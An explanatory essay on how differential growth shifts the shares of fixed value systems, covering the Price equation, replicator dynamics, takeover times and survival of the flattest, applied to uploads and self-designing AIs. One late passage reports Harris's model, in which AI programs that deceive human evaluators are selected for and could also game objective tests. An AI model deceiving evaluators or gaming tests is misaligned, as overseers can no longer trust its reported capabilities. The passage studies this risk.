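# Selection Without Mutation: How Differential Growth Shifts the Mix of Fixed Value Systems

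## How a population's values can shift when nobody's values change

The mix of values in a population can change in two ways. People can change their minds or raise children who disagree with them. Or everyone can keep the same values while some groups grow faster than others, which changes the share of the population that holds each value. Evolutionary biologists call the second process selection. It needs no mutation, as long as the population's values vary to begin with.

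Applying this to values is fairly speculative. Some writers on the long-term future expect that people, or the machines that come after them, will learn to pass their goals on to their successors without error. That would stop the first kind of change, but its effect on the second is much less clear.

### Two groups that never change

Imagine two groups with different goals. Every member keeps those goals for good and every newcomer copies them perfectly. The first group starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources, and its holdings grow at 3 per cent a year. The second starts with 99 per cent and grows at 2. Nobody converts and nobody steals. If growth is continuous, the first group's holdings divided by the second's after $t$ years come to

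$$\frac{1\cdot e^{0.03t}}{99\cdot e^{0.02t}}=\frac{e^{0.01t}}{99}.$$

The groups are equal when this ratio reaches 1, after $100\ln 99$ years, or about 460 years. The first group has 99 per cent of the total when the ratio reaches 99, after about 919 years.

| Year | First group's share | Second group's holdings (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 7.4 |
| 200 | 6.9% | 55 |
| 300 | 16.9% | 403 |
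| 460 | 50% | about 9,800 |
| 919 | 99% | about 96 million |

The dates depend only on the one-point gap between the growth rates, so rates of 13 and 12 per cent would give the same dates. For a long time, hardly anything seems to change. After the first century, a group that started with 1 per cent of the world has 2.7 per cent, and a historian writing then might reasonably omit it.

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. The second group never has a bad year. By the time it is down to 1 per cent of the total, it owns 96 million times what it started with. (The total has by then grown about 9.5 billion-fold, which no planet could supply, so this is arithmetic and nobody should take it for a forecast.)

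A *value system* is the set of an agent's or group's final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. A *type* is all the agents that share one value system, so the example has two types. A type's *share* is its fraction of the population or of the population's resources. Its *growth rate* is the proportional increase in its numbers or resources per unit of time, which biologists call fitness. The *starting mix* is the set of types present at the start and their shares. Biologists call this initial diversity standing variation.

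*Selection* is any change in shares caused by differences in growth rate. *Mutation*, used broadly here, is anything that makes a successor differ from its parent. Examples include a corrupted file, a religious conversion and a change of heart in middle age, counting the older self as the successor of the younger. *Takeover*, which biologists call fixation, occurs as one type's share approaches 100 per cent.

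### The Price equation

An equation that George Price developed around 1970 separates selection from mutation exactly. It splits the change in the average of some property, between an earlier population and a later one, into two parts. One part comes from some parents leaving more offspring than others, and the other comes from offspring differing from their parents. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* calls the first part selection and the second transmission, which is mutation in the broad sense above.

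The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Write $q_i$ for the share of type $i$, $z_i$ for the property of interest in that type, and $w_i$ for the factor by which the type multiplies over the period. A bar means a population average and a prime marks the later population. The change in the average is

$$\Delta\bar z=\sum q_i'z_i'-\sum q_iz_i.$$

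Add and subtract $\sum q_i'z_i$, regroup, and this becomes

$$\Delta\bar z=\sum(\Delta q_i)\,z_i+\sum q_i'\,(\Delta z_i).$$

The first sum holds the changes in shares and the second the changes in the property itself. Since $q_i'=q_iw_i/\bar w$, the same equation has a statistical form, which is the one most biologists use:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

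The covariance is positive when the types that score high on the property also multiply faster. E stands for an average over the whole population. $q_i'$ is the fraction of the later population that *descends from* type $i$, even if those descendants are now of a different type. With perfect copying, everyone who descends from a type belongs to it, so $q_i'$ is also the fraction of the later population that belongs to type $i$.

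If every copy is perfect, $\Delta z_i=0$ for every type and the second term vanishes. This leaves only the first term, the covariance, which does not depend on how accurately types are copied. *The Price Equation Program* also describes this special case. All the shares stay constant only if every type present grows at the same rate.

Let $z$ be 1 for a member of the first group and 0 for a member of the second, so the average of $z$ is the first group's share. Over the first year, the first group multiplies by 1.03045 and the second by 1.02020. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01025, and dividing it by the average growth gives an increase in the share of just under a hundredth of a percentage point.

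Conversion could produce almost the same figure. If both groups grow at the same rate and one in ten thousand of the second group converts to the first each year, the covariance is zero, the second term is 0.99 × 0.0001, and the share again rises by just under a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone with only two censuses, a year apart, could not tell whether differential growth or conversion had caused the rise. The two cases would differ over longer periods, since conversion at that rate would take about 6,800 years to bring the first group to half the population.

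Price also showed that the covariance is the variance of the property multiplied by how steeply growth rises with it. Gardner sees this as Darwin's basic argument that selection occurs when there is variation and that variation is associated with fitness. With two types, the variance is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.0099 at the start of the example and 0.25 at the halfway point. The first group's share therefore grows by a hundredth of a percentage point in the first year, but by a quarter of a percentage point a year when the groups are equal in size. A population with a single type has no variance, so selection cannot change its makeup.

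Some theorists find the equation empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Frank and Gardner both accept that it is an identity, true of any two populations, and Frank adds that its abstract form lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds of selection. The identity is enough for the puzzle about values, because the claim that perfect copying by itself freezes the shares is a logical one, and one line of algebra refutes it. But the algebra doesn't provide the covariance, so researchers still have to find out whether real value systems grow at different rates, by how much, and for how long.

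### Why anyone expects near-perfect copying

Perfect copying is a bad assumption for humans. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2014) points out that nothing ensures that values held by 1 per cent of this generation will be held by 1 per cent of the next, and that individuals' values also drift during their lifetimes. He attributes this to biology, which people inherited from evolution and barely understand. Minds that people design might not change in these ways.

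In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes ways to prevent mutation when minds or machines are copied. Uploads, which are human minds run as software, could check several times that a copy matches the original before anyone runs it. Designers of self-replicating machines could encrypt the control systems so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of altering it. Error-correcting codes would deal with ordinary copying mistakes.

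Such codes work through redundancy. The simplest version stores each bit three times and takes the majority value, so a single flipped copy doesn't change the result. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion, and more copies lower that rate further.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how present events might shape the very long run, applies the idea to artificial general intelligence. The owners of such a system could keep copies of its neural weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, in several places. They could also reload the original from time to time to check whether later versions still had the same goals. The essay predicts that most future beings will be designed and that their makers will choose their preferences.

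Copying a file perfectly does not make an agent's goals permanent, because an agent that keeps learning will come to differ from the file. Bostrom names several ways new variants could arise without copying errors: minds that share and recombine modules, enhancements with unforeseen side effects, ordinary growing up, and new ideas. Reloading the original helps only if the original can recognise a changed goal in a successor that knows far more than it does. The case for exact preservation of values is therefore weaker than the very strong case for exact copying of data, and it depends on technology that nobody has yet built.

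### A closed list with open shares

If the technology does work, no new value systems can appear, though an existing one can disappear if its last holders die. This is a real limit, since biological evolution depends on mutation for new material. But the shares of the existing value systems can still change.

Perfect delegation to successors keeps the distribution of values fixed only if the holders of each set of values grow at the average rate. One intuition is that perfect delegation alone is enough. In Christiano's version, if 1 per cent of the world's machine intelligences share someone's values and own 1 per cent of its resources, then 1 per cent of all new machine intelligences will share those values, and the same holds at the next step. This assumes that the 1 per cent also build 1 per cent of the new machines.

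In Christiano's model, values that favour spending now over investing lose share until extremely patient values hold the great majority of resources. The distribution settles only after that. He calls the whole scenario plausible but very far from certain.

Bostrom imagines agents who value things like consciousness, play and art for their own sake, and who manage to stop every dangerous mutant from arising. He argues that their efforts would be "to no avail" if the original population already contained some individuals bent on maximising their own growth, because they would multiply and eventually dominate. He thinks it is safe to assume that such people exist today, and that some would upload themselves, make many copies and gladly give up leisure to get ahead.

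The two positions agree that shares shift while growth rates differ and stop shifting when they no longer do, but they disagree about whether the differences last. If an agent with almost any goals can choose to invest like the fastest grower and enjoy the proceeds later, selection removes the impatient agents and then stops. If some goals slow their holders' growth year after year, because pursuing them at all uses up time and resources, selection continues.

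Bostrom distinguishes types that lose their resources and die out from types that survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but with an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. The second group in the example is of the surviving kind, and many people would be content with 96 million times their present holdings. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because the fast growers would have used resources that could have served better purposes. That judgement is strongest where resources are finite and one type's expansion uses up another's opportunities.

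Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and none is sufficient alone. Mathematics gives the consequences of growth rates, but the rates have to come from elsewhere. Economic models derive them from people's preferences about saving, which the modeller assumes are fixed. In controlled experiments, researchers can rule out mutation or keep it very low and measure how the shares change, but the types are strategies or genetic lines, which have no values in the ordinary sense. Religious communities do have values, and demographers have long records of their growth, but members convert and leave, so both terms of the Price equation contribute to the change. Arguments about advanced civilizations address perfect goal preservation directly, but there are no observations to test them against.

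## What the starting mix determines in advance

If every copy is perfect and every type grows at a constant rate, the starting shares and growth rates determine every later share. Constant rates are a strong assumption, and growth that isn't exponential can lead to quite different outcomes. But the exponential case has an exact solution, and most arguments about values and selection implicitly rely on it.

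### From growth rates to shares

Let $n_i$ be the resources of type $i$ and $r_i$ its growth rate, so that $dn_i/dt=r_in_i$. Its share is $x_i=n_i/\sum_j n_j$, which is the $q_i$ of the Price equation. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\frac{r_in_i}{\sum_j n_j}-\frac{n_i\sum_j r_jn_j}{\left(\sum_j n_j\right)^2}=x_i(r_i-\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\sum_j x_jr_j.$$

This is the *replicator equation*. A type's share rises in proportion to how far its growth rate exceeds the population average. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, John Baez (2021) derives it the same way for the more general case where growth rates may depend on the number of each type.

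The average growth rate rises as faster-growing types gain share. A type with an intermediate growth rate can therefore gain share for centuries while it grows faster than the average, then lose everything it gained once the average passes it.

With constant rates there is no need to solve the equation directly. Each type's resources are $n_i(0)e^{r_it}$, and dividing by the total gives

$$x_i(t)=\frac{x_i(0)\,e^{r_it}}{\sum_j x_j(0)\,e^{r_jt}}.$$

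*Emergence of clones in sexual populations* (Neher, Vucelja and colleagues, 2012) points out that this formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of finding a physical system in each of its possible states. Time takes the place of inverse temperature, so a population changes over time much as a material does when it cools. Every type contributes to the average at the start, but by the end only the fastest-growing type does.

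As with the two groups, only the differences between growth rates affect the shares, so a boom that raises every type's growth rate by the same amount has no effect on them. A type that starts with a share of zero stays at zero.

### How long a takeover takes

The ratio between two types' shares is easier to follow than the shares themselves, because the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{x_i(t)}{x_j(t)}=\frac{x_i(0)}{x_j(0)}\,e^{(r_i-r_j)t}.$$

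The logarithm of this ratio changes by the same amount every year. For one type against a rest-of-the-world that all grows at a single rate, the ratio is the type's odds, $x/(1-x)$, and the waiting time is the change in log-odds divided by the difference in growth rates:

$$t=\frac{1}{\Delta r}\left[\ln\frac{x(t)}{1-x(t)}-\ln\frac{x(0)}{1-x(0)}\right].$$

A type that starts with a billionth of the world's resources and grows one percentage point faster than everyone else holds half of them after about 2,070 years. Its share stays below 1 per cent for the first 1,600 of those years.

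| Starting share | Years to reach half, 1-point advantage | Years to reach half, 0.1-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 4,600 |
| 1 in a million | 1,380 | 13,800 |
| 1 in a billion | 2,070 | 20,700 |
| 1 in a trillion | 2,760 | 27,600 |

If the growth advantage is one percentage point, making the type a thousand times rarer adds about 690 years to the wait, whereas making the advantage ten times smaller multiplies the wait by ten. So over the long run, a value system's growth rate matters much more than how many people hold it today. The exception is a value system that nobody holds, which stays at zero however much time passes.

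The arithmetic supports Bostrom's argument in one respect: the original population needs to include only a few people bent on maximising their own growth. His argument also requires their advantage to last for two thousand years, which is an empirical claim that we can't support with arithmetic.

If two types share the highest growth rate, the exponent in the ratio is zero, so they keep their starting ratio forever, however small their initial shares. Suppose one begins with one millionth of the world's resources and the other with three millionths. As the shares of all slower-growing types shrink toward zero, these two approach a quarter and three quarters of the total. If their annual growth rates differ slightly, the ratio changes slowly. With a gap of a thousandth of a percentage point, it takes about 69,000 years to double.

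### Fisher's theorem

The average growth rate rises as the fast types gain, and the replicator equation gives the speed. With constant $r_i$,

$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt}=\sum_i r_i\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_i x_ir_i(r_i-\bar r)=\sum_i x_i(r_i-\bar r)^2=\mathrm{Var}(r).$$

The third step subtracts $\bar r\sum_i x_i(r_i-\bar r)$, which is zero. The average therefore rises at a rate equal to the variance in growth rates. It cannot fall, and it stops rising only when every remaining type grows at the same rate.

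This is a version of what the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. Biologists have argued about it ever since, because the average growth of a real population often fails to rise in this way. Price, and later Warren Ewens and A. W. F. Edwards, argued that Fisher meant only the part of the change that comes from changing shares, not the part that comes from changes in the growth rates themselves. As Baez notes, the second part is zero when the rates are constant, and then the simple reading is correct.

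For populations that grow in steps, Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, measure growth by the factor $R$ by which a type multiplies in a generation. They find that the average of $R$ rises each generation by the variance of $R$ divided by that average. They conclude that Fisher's theorem is wrong for fitness in its most ordinary sense and right for the continuous growth rate, which is what Fisher had in mind. Average growth changes in the same direction under both measures.

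In the example of two groups growing at 3 and 2 per cent, the average growth rate climbs from 2.01 per cent towards 3, and it climbs fastest when the two groups are equal in size. An economist in that world would see growth speed up for centuries even though neither group had started growing faster.

### Values that come along for the ride

The same algebra works for any property $z$ that differs between types and stays fixed within them:

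$$\frac{d\bar z}{dt}=\sum_i x_iz_i(r_i-\bar r)=\mathrm{Cov}(z,r).$$

This is the selection term of the Price equation in continuous time, and it is the only way a value can become more common. A value can do so without causing any growth itself, as long as it belongs to the faster-growing types.

The covariance can also change sign while everyone's goals and growth rates stay the same. Suppose half of the world's resources belong to people who want to protect wild nature, and these resources grow at 1 per cent a year. Another 49 per cent belong to people who don't care about nature, and grow at 2 per cent. The last 1 per cent belong to a second group who want to protect nature, and grow at 3 per cent. People who want to protect nature therefore start with 51 per cent of all resources. Their share falls by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year and keeps falling for nearly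 two centuries, to a low of 22 per cent. It then rises, reaches 51 per cent again about 390 years after the start, and continues towards 100 per cent.

Selection works against slow growth. At first, most of the slow growers happen to care about nature, so anyone who looked at the first century of data would wrongly conclude that selection works against caring about nature. Covariances measured today are a poor guide to the end state, which depends on what the fastest-growing type values.

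### A ceiling and a fixed path

The average growth rate is a weighted average of the rates present, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Under perfect copying, the fastest type in the starting mix is a ceiling on what selection can reach. (Breeders of plants and animals do get past their best founder, because sex shuffles genes into new combinations and the offspring aren't copies.)

The route to the ceiling follows from the starting mix too. Define

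$$K(t)=\ln\sum_j x_j(0)\,e^{r_jt}.$$

Ahmed and colleagues give this function a simple meaning: it is the logarithm of the factor by which the whole population has grown by time $t$. Its slope is

$$K'(t)=\frac{\sum_j r_jx_j(0)\,e^{r_jt}}{\sum_j x_j(0)\,e^{r_jt}}=\bar r(t),$$

the average growth rate at that time, and its second derivative is the variance. Statisticians call $K$ the cumulant generating function of the starting growth rates. Everything about the future average is in it at time zero.

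Fisher's theorem gives the next change in the average growth rate from the current variance. But the variance also changes, at a rate that depends on the skewness of the distribution, and the skewness changes at a rate that depends on a higher-order quantity, and so on without end. Critics called the theorem "dynamically insufficient" because it couldn't predict more than one step. Smerlak and Youssef (2015), in *Limiting fitness distributions in evolutionary dynamics*, call this view too pessimistic. They solve the whole chain of equations at once, including mutation. Without mutation, the distribution of growth rates at any time is the starting distribution reweighted by $e^{rt}$.

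The starting mix determines the future, but nobody is likely to know it well enough to predict that future, because the prediction depends on the whole distribution, including types too rare for anyone to notice. Suppose a third group starts with one billionth of all resources and grows at 4 per cent. Adding it leaves the starting average and variance the same to several decimal places. The first nine centuries also look almost the same, and in year 919 the 3 per cent group holds about 99 per cent of all resources, while the third group holds a tenth of a per cent. The third group draws level with the 3 per cent group around year 1,610 and then takes over. A survey of a hundred million people at the start would most likely have missed the third group, if each group's share of people matched its share of resources.

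The shape of the starting distribution near its top determines how the average growth rate approaches its ceiling, the fastest rate in the mix. If there are very many types, with growth rates spread evenly from zero to 3 per cent, the average eventually lags the ceiling by $1/t$, where $t$ is in years. The average is 2.9 per cent after a thousand years and 2.99 per cent after ten thousand. Selection eventually slows because it uses up the variance in growth rates that drives it. But a mix with a long tail of rare fast growers has positive skewness, so its variance rises before it falls, and selection speeds up first.

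Smerlak and Youssef also simulated a population of 100,000 in 500 speed classes. Members initially averaged between 1 and 5.5 offspring per generation, and the fastest possible class had 10. Mutations were rare and mostly harmful. Selection first used up the existing variation, and growth rates bunched up at the top of the starting range. New mutations drove further gains only after that. With a fixed list of value systems, only the first phase would occur, because no mutations would add new ones.

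### How much selection can choose

A different way to measure the effect of selection is to ask how much information it adds. The standard measure compares the later shares with the starting ones:

$$D(t)=\sum_i x_i(t)\,\log_2\frac{x_i(t)}{x_i(0)}.$$

Information theorists call this the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. Baez describes it as the amount someone learns in moving from the old distribution to the new one. The unit is the bit, which is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

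$D$ can't exceed $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the starting share of the eventual winner. The winner grows fastest, so no other type's share has multiplied by more than the winner's at any time. The winner's share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it can't have multiplied by more than $1/p$. Every logarithm in the sum is therefore at most $\log_2(1/p)$, and so is their average. $D$ rises steadily towards this limit and reaches it when the takeover is complete. If several types tie for fastest, $p$ is their combined starting share.

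The limit is 6.6 bits for a winner that starts at 1 per cent and just under 30 bits for one that starts at a billionth. Thirty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one item out of a billion, and selection here only picks out an existing type, adding nothing to it. If a type's goals and abilities fill a one-terabyte file, all 8 trillion of its bits were there at the start.

Fisher's theorem and this measure are close relatives. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) treats information as the basic quantity and the variance in fitness as an algebraic equivalent of it. With constant growth rates the connection is exact. Measured in natural logarithms, the divergence of the later shares from the earlier ones plus the divergence of the earlier from the later comes to

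$$t\,[\bar r(t)-\bar r(0)].$$

Over a short time this is the variance multiplied by $t^2$.

Biological evolution has evidently produced far more than 30 bits. The geneticist Motoo Kimura made the first estimate in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), which put the total at around 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago. But his estimate was for selection of random mutations, where each useful mutation starts out rare and brings a new $\log_2(1/p)$ with it. Perfect copying adds no new variants, so selection is limited to those on the original list.

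Kimura's reasoning left out chance, which matters in any finite population. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure how far selection shifts the odds of each outcome from what chance alone would produce. A type with one member in a population of $N$ and no advantage has a $1/N$ chance of eventually taking over. If selection makes its takeover certain, the information gained is $\log_2N$ bits, the same as the formula above with $p=1/N$. If selection only improves the odds, the gain is smaller.

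They also prove a limit on how fast information can accumulate, and it is looser than earlier limits by a factor of $N$. When selection is weak, random drift can carry variants to takeover, and selection only has to shift the odds of which one does. Without drift, the same result requires much larger differences in growth. Drift therefore reduces the selection needed for each bit, but a type that starts from a single copy still can't yield more than $\log_2 N$ bits.

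### More types, and very small ones

A more diverse starting mix should contain a faster fastest type. How much faster depends on how growth rates vary, and the case biologists know best is the bell curve. The chance that a random draw lies more than $k$ standard deviations above the average is very roughly $e^{-k^2/2}$. Among $N$ draws, the best one should lie near the point where $Ne^{-k^2/2}=1$, which gives

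$$r_{\max}-\bar r(0)\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

This ceiling rises very slowly with the number of types. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ is half a percentage point, the ceiling is about 1.9 points above the starting average for a thousand types, 2.6 for a million, and 3.2 for a billion. The approximation is too high for small $N$, and the best of a thousand draws is usually nearer 1.6 points above the average.

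Neher and colleagues calculate that, in a population of $N$ types that each start with one member, the average growth rate rises by a steady $\sigma^2$ a year, with many types contributing, until about $\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$ years have passed. With a billion types and the same half-point spread, this takes roughly 1,290 years. Then a few of the fastest-growing types come to dominate the population. The chance that two randomly chosen members belong to the same type is close to zero before that date and reaches one half at twice that time. The change was gradual in their simulations because it is sharp only in enormous populations.

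Genetic fitness often follows a bell curve because it is the sum of many small effects, but the growth rates of value systems might not. If a few goals lead to much faster growth than all the others, the ceiling on growth depends on whether anyone starts with those goals, not on how many types there are.

Chance can wipe out a small group even if its type grows on average. The analysis so far ignores this because it treats each type as a smooth quantity that multiplies by the same factor each year. Suppose each member of a type produces a copy at a rate of 3 per cent a year and dies at a rate of 2 per cent, at random. The type grows at 1 per cent a year on average, but a single member's line dies out with probability 2/3. The lines of ten members all die out with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, about 1.7 per cent, and for a hundred members the risk is negligible.

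Faster turnover makes a lone founder's line more likely to die out. With copies at 30 per cent and deaths at 29, average growth is still 1 per cent, but the line now fails about 97 times in 100. In the model that Neher and colleagues use, most starting types die out quickly, even very fit ones. The surviving fraction is about $\sigma$ per generation, or 5 per cent for the value in their simulations.

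When copying is perfect, an extinct type can't return, and if it was the fastest-growing, the highest growth rate the population can reach falls to that of the next-fastest type. So the starting mix determines the outcome for types with many members, but only the odds for types with few. The table of takeover times therefore greatly overstates the threat from a single member whose goal is to grow as fast as possible, but is about right for a few hundred of them.

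### What copying errors change

Perfect copying is easier to judge next to the alternative. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from the standard biological model, in which type $i$ multiplies by a factor $f_i$ each generation and some offspring belong to other types. With this factor as the property of interest, the Price equation becomes

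$$\langle f\rangle_{t+1}-\langle f\rangle_t=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\langle f\rangle_t}+\sum_i x_i^{\mathrm{sel}}\,(f_i'-f_i),$$

where $x_i^{\mathrm{sel}}$ is the share of type $i$ after selection and $f_i'$ is the average factor among its offspring. If nothing mutates, the second term is zero, and average fitness rises until only the types with the highest fitness in the original population remain. If errors mostly do harm, the second term is negative, and it can cancel the first or outweigh it.

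Ahmed and colleagues simulated an influenza-based population of about a million individuals over 4,000 generations. Each offspring had a one in five chance of acquiring a harmful mutation. Average fitness settled at 0.800 of the best possible value. Their theory predicts the same figure, because average fitness at equilibrium equals the best fitness multiplied by the fraction of offspring that escape mutation. When they started the population from a broad mix of fitness levels, it reached essentially the same equilibrium.

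Errors of this kind protect slow growers. In the example of two groups growing at 3 and 2 per cent, suppose that each year 0.2 per cent of the fast group's resources leak to people who share the slow group's goals, perhaps because some heirs rebel. The fast group's share $x$ then changes at the rate $x[0.01(1-x)-0.002]$ and levels off at 80 per cent. With a leak of 1 per cent a year or more, its share falls toward zero, and without a leak it approaches 100 per cent. If the slow group persuaded everyone to adopt perfect goal preservation in order to protect its own values, it would end the transfers that keep its own share from shrinking toward zero.

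### Survival of the flattest

Copying errors can also change which type wins. A fast-growing type whose faulty copies grow much more slowly can lose to a slower type whose faulty copies grow nearly as fast as it does. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because, if growth rate is plotted as height and similar types are placed close together, the winner sits on a low, broad hill and the loser on a tall, narrow peak.

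Harris gives a formula for peaks shaped like bell curves. A population around a peak of height $f_{\max}$ multiplies in the long run by

$$\lambda=f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}$$

per generation. Here $\nu$ is the variance of the copying errors divided by the squared width of the peak, and $d$ is the number of independent ways in which types can differ. Take $d=2$. A peak of height 2 that is as narrow as the typical error has $\nu=1$ and $\lambda=0.76$. A hill half as high and ten times as wide has $\nu=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.90$, so it wins. With perfect copying $\nu$ is zero for both, the bracket equals 1, and the tall peak wins by two to one.

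In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (2007), Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues tested the idea on a livestock virus. They grew two populations for about 100 generations in the same conditions. One replicated faster, while the other was more robust to mutation: a typical harmful mutation reduced its fitness by about 6 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the fast population. In direct competition, the fast population won. When the team added a chemical that raises the mutation rate, the fast population's advantage shrank as the dose increased, and above about 30 micrograms per millilitre the robust population won. A second chemical also shifted the competition towards the robust population.

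The reversal is convincing, but the explanation is a little less certain because the two viruses differed at 54 places in their genomes and might have differed in some other way that mattered. The team sequenced viruses from the treated populations to check whether the robust one was keeping the chemical out. It still carried more mutations than the other virus, so keeping the chemical out can't explain the result.

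Software replicators behave similarly. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* describes 40 pairs of populations of self-copying programs, in which one population of each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. The results confirmed the prediction that selection at high mutation rates favours the cluster of related programs with the highest average replication rate, which need not contain the fastest individual replicator. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, fatal mutations became rarer as the networks evolved, and harmless or mildly harmful ones became more common.

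For value systems, this suggests that inexact copying favors goals that survive small errors, and that exact copying removes that advantage. A value system that grows quickly when its members follow it to the letter, but collapses when they don't, would be unlikely to last under human inheritance, which is inexact. It would do very well if error-correcting codes kept every copy the same.

### AIs that design their successors

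An AI system that designs its own successor might deliberately change almost everything in one step, whereas mutations are small and random. Harris models this as an endless branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, and no lineage returns to an earlier program. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and that allocation is the program's fitness.

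Fitness need not rise in this model. The simplest tree is a single line of programs, each designing only the next. With no alternatives to select between, the fitness values along the line can be anything, including a sequence that falls to zero. This is consistent with the mathematics of selection, though it seems odd that a capable system would keep designing worse successors.

The *lineage exponent* determines the long-run outcome. It is the average factor per generation by which a program's descendants multiply over a very long time. If one set of programs has a reliably higher exponent than all the others, that set takes over, for the same reason that log-odds grow steadily in the replicator equation. A perfect copier's exponent is its own growth factor, so the rule that the fastest type wins is a special case of this theorem.

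Harris then adds a small amount of faithful copying. Suppose each offspring has at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of being a "locked" copy of its parent, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies of itself. If the fitness that the tree can reach has an upper limit, average fitness then converges on the best reachable value. Say the limit is 2 and $\eta$ is 10 per cent. At most 90 per cent of the offspring of unlocked programs are unlocked, so the unlocked population multiplies by at most 1.8 per generation. Locked copies of any program with a fitness above 1.8 outgrow the unlocked population and eventually replace it. Whenever a fitter program appears, at least a tenth of its offspring are locked copies, and these outgrow the earlier locked copies.

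Under a weaker condition, average fitness can go up and down forever. Suppose each program has only a fixed chance $\eta$ of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, with no guarantee about the generations after that. The long-run growth factor is then at least $\eta$ times the best reachable fitness. This bound applies to growth averaged over many generations, so average fitness can still drop temporarily to low values.

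Faithful copying therefore limits selection and also lets it run to completion. When all copies are exact, the limit is the best type present at the start. When most offspring are new designs and a few are exact copies, the limit rises to the best type that the search can reach. In both cases, exact copying lets the winner keep its gains and approach 100 per cent of the population. Preserving goals to limit evolution therefore protects against competitors that don't exist yet, but not against those already present.

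Harris's last application assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from real capability and one from deceiving its human evaluators. With locking and bounded fitness, both parts converge on their highest reachable values, so evaluators who reward the total also get the most deception reachable in the tree. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for fooling people, though programs could still learn to game the tests.

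The convergence result has several weak points. It gives no rate, so convergence might take a very long time when $\eta$ is small. It also requires the upper limit on fitness. Without one, each new program can be so much fitter than everything before it that its failed offspring repeatedly make up a large part of the population, and Harris leaves open whether average fitness can keep falling back to low levels. Finally, the model treats the population as a continuous quantity, so a promising program with a tiny share never dies out through bad luck, though most rare types do in the simulations of cloned organisms.

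The largest omission, which Harris acknowledges, is that the programs never interact. They can't communicate, form coalitions, borrow each other's code or change their designs in response to what their rivals or human overseers do. Each program's fitness is a fixed number that doesn't depend on how many other programs exist.

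## When the fastest-growing group does not take over

Under constant exponential growth, the fastest-growing type takes over no matter how rare it is at the start. But real growth rates change. They can depend on a type's current size or on the other types around it, and growth eventually runs out of room. Any of these can change which type takes over or prevent any type from doing so.

### Growth that depends on size

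The simplest equation in which size matters is

$$\frac{dn}{dt}=kn^p,$$

where $n$ is a type's resources and $k$ is a constant for that type. Its growth rate is $kn^{p-1}$. If $p=1$ this is just $k$, and growth is exponential. If $p$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as the type gets larger (sub-exponential growth), and if $p$ is above 1, it rises (super-exponential growth). Whenever $p$ isn't 1, the solution is

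$$n(t)=\left[n_0^{1-p}+(1-p)kt\right]^{1/(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ below 1, the term containing $t$ eventually swamps the one containing the starting size $n_0$. The ratio between two types therefore settles at

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2}\to\left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/(1-p)}.$$

The final ratio does not depend on the starting sizes. If $p$ is one half and the two constants are 3 and 2, the types end up in a ratio of 9 to 4, or 69 and 31 per cent, whether the first type began with 1 per cent of the total or 99. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) shows that the ratio is the same when the total size of the population stays constant. The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry named this coexistence "survival of everybody".

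A type can survive with a very small share. If $p$ is 0.9, the exponent is 10 and the first type ends up with 98.3 per cent. If $p$ is 0.99, the second type's final share is about 2 parts in a billion billion.

Chemists first saw sub-exponential growth in short DNA-like strands that copy themselves without enzymes. A strand and its copy tend to stick together, and a stuck pair can't serve as a template until it separates. At high concentrations nearly all the strands are in pairs. Since each pair takes two free strands to form, the number of free strands rises only as the square root of the total, so $p$ is about one half.

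Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, point out that types coexist only if each one limits its own growth more than it limits the growth of others. If any strand pairs equally well with any other, a rise in the total slows every type by the same factor, and the faster type still takes over. A shortage of land is like this because it slows every group. A monastic order that lives on donations from outsiders is closer to the case where types coexist, because each new monastery has to share donors with the order's existing ones.

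The equation also exaggerates how safe rare types are. As $n$ approaches zero, the growth rate $kn^{p-1}$ becomes infinite, so no type can die out. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) replaces the equation with a model that tracks single and paired strands separately. In that model, rare types grow at a finite rate, and the slower ones die out if their growth can't replace the strands that flow out of the system.

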